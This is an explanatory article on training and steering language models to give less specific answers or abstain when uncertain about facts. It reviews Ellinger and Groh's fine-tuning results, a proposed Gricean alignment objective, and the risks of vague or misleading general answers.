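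A second set of targets came from GRANOLA questions, such as who founded a company. Ellinger and Groh supplied the correct answer at each level of detail and checked whether the model gave it a higher average log-probability than 20 wrong answers at the same level. To pass, the correct answer had to score higher under three wordings of the question. The target was the most specific answer that passed, provided that every more general one also passed. This produced only 69 to 85 examples per model, compared with more than 3,000 from the biographies.

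Both kinds of target depend on the model's outputs and their probabilities, not on its activations. Training then minimised

loss = Σ wᵢ × (average surprisal of target i)

which makes the target answers more probable. The weights wᵢ gave abstentions half the usual importance. In a trial on the smallest model, leaving out the abstentions raised accuracy on dates from 64% to 79%, but the model also made more errors.

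The evaluation gave correct answers a value based on how far they narrowed down the possibilities:

value = log(initial range / remaining range) / log(initial range / finest range)

For dates, the initial range is 1,000 years and the finest is a day, so an exact date scores 1, a year 0.54 and a century 0.18. For places, the range is measured in number of cities, so a city scores 1, a country about 0.5 and a continent 0.18. Abstaining scores 0 and an error −1.

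Fine-tuning raised the average score for dates in all four models and for places in all but Gemma. The table, based on the published scores, shows how often each model was right, was wrong or gave no answer, as percentages in that order.

| Model | Dates before | Dates after | Places before | Places after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14 / 86 / 1 | 56 / 14 / 30 | 31 / 65 / 4 | 48 / 8 / 44 |
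| Ministral 3 3B | 38 / 61 / 0 | 70 / 10 / 20 | 44 / 56 / 0 | 32 / 6 / 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61 / 39 / 0 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 40 / 59 / 0 | 65 / 18 / 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50 / 48 / 2 | 63 / 36 / 2 | 59 / 40 / 1 | 61 / 39 / 0 |

Qwen's results on places are close to what a Gricean retreat should produce. Errors fell by more than two thirds, correct answers rose, and the model abstained on only a sixth of the questions. Ministral mostly learned to abstain on places, and it answered correctly less often. Both models' scores improved, so a better score alone doesn't show that a model has learned to give general answers.

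The improvement also depends on penalising errors. If errors are not penalised, fine-tuning lowers the score on places for all four models, most sharply for Ministral, whose score falls from 43.9 to 11.1 out of 100.

A cruder approach is to give every answer at the same level of detail, such as the year or the country. Ellinger and Groh chose the best level for each model after seeing the test results, which gave this approach an advantage. Fine-tuning still scored higher on both dates and places for the three smaller models, although its lead on dates was only 0.1 points out of 100 for the smallest model. For Gemma, giving only the year scored 29.9 on dates, well above the fine-tuned model's 15.5.

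A control experiment on the smallest model suggests that agreement between answers made the targets useful. When the targets were single answers from the model, rewritten in the same way, accuracy and average score fell slightly below those of the original model.

### New kinds of question

The models then answered questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, none of which had appeared in training. Voltaire wrote *Henriade*, but the smallest model originally named Jean Racine. After training, it answered "a French author", which is correct. Qwen's share of correct answers rose from 20% to 53%.

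Gemma's correct answers also increased, from 25% to 36%, but its errors rose from 24% to 61%. Its abstentions fell from about half of these questions to 3%. The training targets probably contributed to this. Gemma's repeated answers about famous people usually agreed, even when they were wrong, so its training data included 1,318 exact dates and only 105 abstentions. The smallest model's data had 89 exact dates and 748 abstentions. Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring more than 80% agreement might help, but they didn't retrain the models to test this.

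The link between low confidence and more general answers varied in strength. On these and two other sets of questions, the odds of a more general answer were 1.3 to 11 times as high for the least confident quarter of the original answers as for the most confident quarter. Confidence here means an answer's average log-probability.

These results are less informative about someone like Peiper. Nearly everyone in the biographical set is famous, so the models' uncertainty was usually about details of a familiar person's life rather than who the person was.

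### What Gricean alignment would require

To correct Pythia's preference for specific answers, Srinivas and colleagues propose Gricean alignment, a training or steering objective that would make how specific the model's answers are depend on whether it knows the entity. They leave building one to future work, and existing methods for giving general answers rely on other signals.

| Work | Signal | Reads activations? | What it changes |
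| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRAG | Agreement between sampled answers | No | The final answer |
| Goren and colleagues | Confidence stated by the model | No | Claims in a finished answer |
| Huang and colleagues | Support from external evidence | No | Claims in a finished answer |
| Ellinger and Groh | Agreement between answers, and token probabilities | No | The model's weights |
| Srinivas and colleagues | Probes for familiarity and specificity | Yes | Nothing |

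Such an objective would take a familiarity score as input, which existing probes can supply before the model answers. But one score isn't enough to decide how much detail is safe, because that takes a separate probability for each level of detail, such as the town, region and country in the birthplace example. A developer could estimate these probabilities by grouping names with similar familiarity scores and counting how often the model's answers at each level are right. For the least familiar group, the estimates might resemble the invented 0.04, 0.2 and 0.7.

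Even then, the score would be the same for every question about a given person, so it wouldn't prevent errors like Claude's about Andrej Karpathy. Agreement between sampled answers varies from one question to the next, so combining it with familiarity should work better than familiarity alone.

The target would be the answer at the level with the highest expected score, or an abstention if every level's expected score were below zero. The GRANOLA lists and the place and date hierarchies used by Ellinger and Groh already supply answers at several levels. For facts without an existing hierarchy, a model could write the general versions, as in selective abstraction. In a hand-checked sample of 582 such steps, Goren and colleagues found that 96% produced a more general claim that followed from the previous one.

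The penalty has to discourage unsupported detail without encouraging vagueness. In reinforcement learning, the reward could follow the usual design for abstention, except that more general correct answers would get a smaller reward. Ellinger and Groh use this kind of scoring to evaluate models, but their training loss doesn't penalize factual errors. If 16 of 20 answers agree on a false date, the loss makes that date more probable.

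No existing method couples the specificity of an answer to the model's familiarity signal. Training on familiarity-based targets wouldn't guarantee this coupling, since the model could rely on a general sense of difficulty instead, as it can in abstention tuning. An interchange test could also check for the coupling by copying the familiarity signal's value from a known name into a prompt about an unknown one. If the coupling exists, the answer should become more specific, even though the model has no more facts about the person.

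Steering a model toward less specific answers would avoid retraining, but it requires a direction that reliably controls specificity. The specificity probe's direction is a candidate but hasn't been tested. Ferrando and colleagues' steering made an answer about Leo Barnhorst less specific, but that is only one example.

### When a general answer is worse

A general answer can be true and still useless. Gpt-oss-20b's original biography of the film director George Cukor was 70% unsupported. At a threshold of 98, selective abstraction reduced this to 17%, but the text kept only 18% of its information and said he was "an older adult" at the end of his life. Ellinger and Groh compared their models with templates such as "was written by an author", which are true of every book. Both before and after training, the templates beat each model more often than they lost to it, because a wrong answer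 counts as worse than an empty one.

Huang and colleagues warn that developers could use vagueness to make a weak system look trustworthy. They recommend reporting both the share of claims that are supported and how much supported detail remains. Goren and colleagues report that human and automated judges generally preferred the edited, less detailed answers to the originals, though the strength of the preference varied between models.

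General answers can also be false, especially when the model is consistently wrong. Before training, Gemma gave the chemist Harold Urey's date of birth as 29 January 1898. All 20 of its sampled answers agreed on the year, so after training it answered "1898", but Urey was born in April 1893. The shorter answer contains one error instead of several, but it may look more careful than it is. Methods based on stated confidence have the same weakness. At a threshold of 75, the Cukor biography still gave an exact date of death in August 1993, ten years too late.

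Readers also can't tell from a general answer why it is general. Someone who sees "Australia" may assume the model could have named the town but gave only the country because that was enough. Goren and colleagues recommend disclosing when software has made an answer less specific, and Ellinger and Groh suggest adding words that express uncertainty to general answers.

The loss of detail may also be uneven. Ellinger and Groh warn that models may give more general answers, or abstain more often, about under-represented people and regions. A model trained mostly on English text might name the home town of an Australian cyclist but only the continent of an equally successful Kenyan one. Both answers could be as specific as the model's knowledge allows, and its average score could still be high. A developer would notice the difference only by measuring accuracy and retained detail separately for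 each region.
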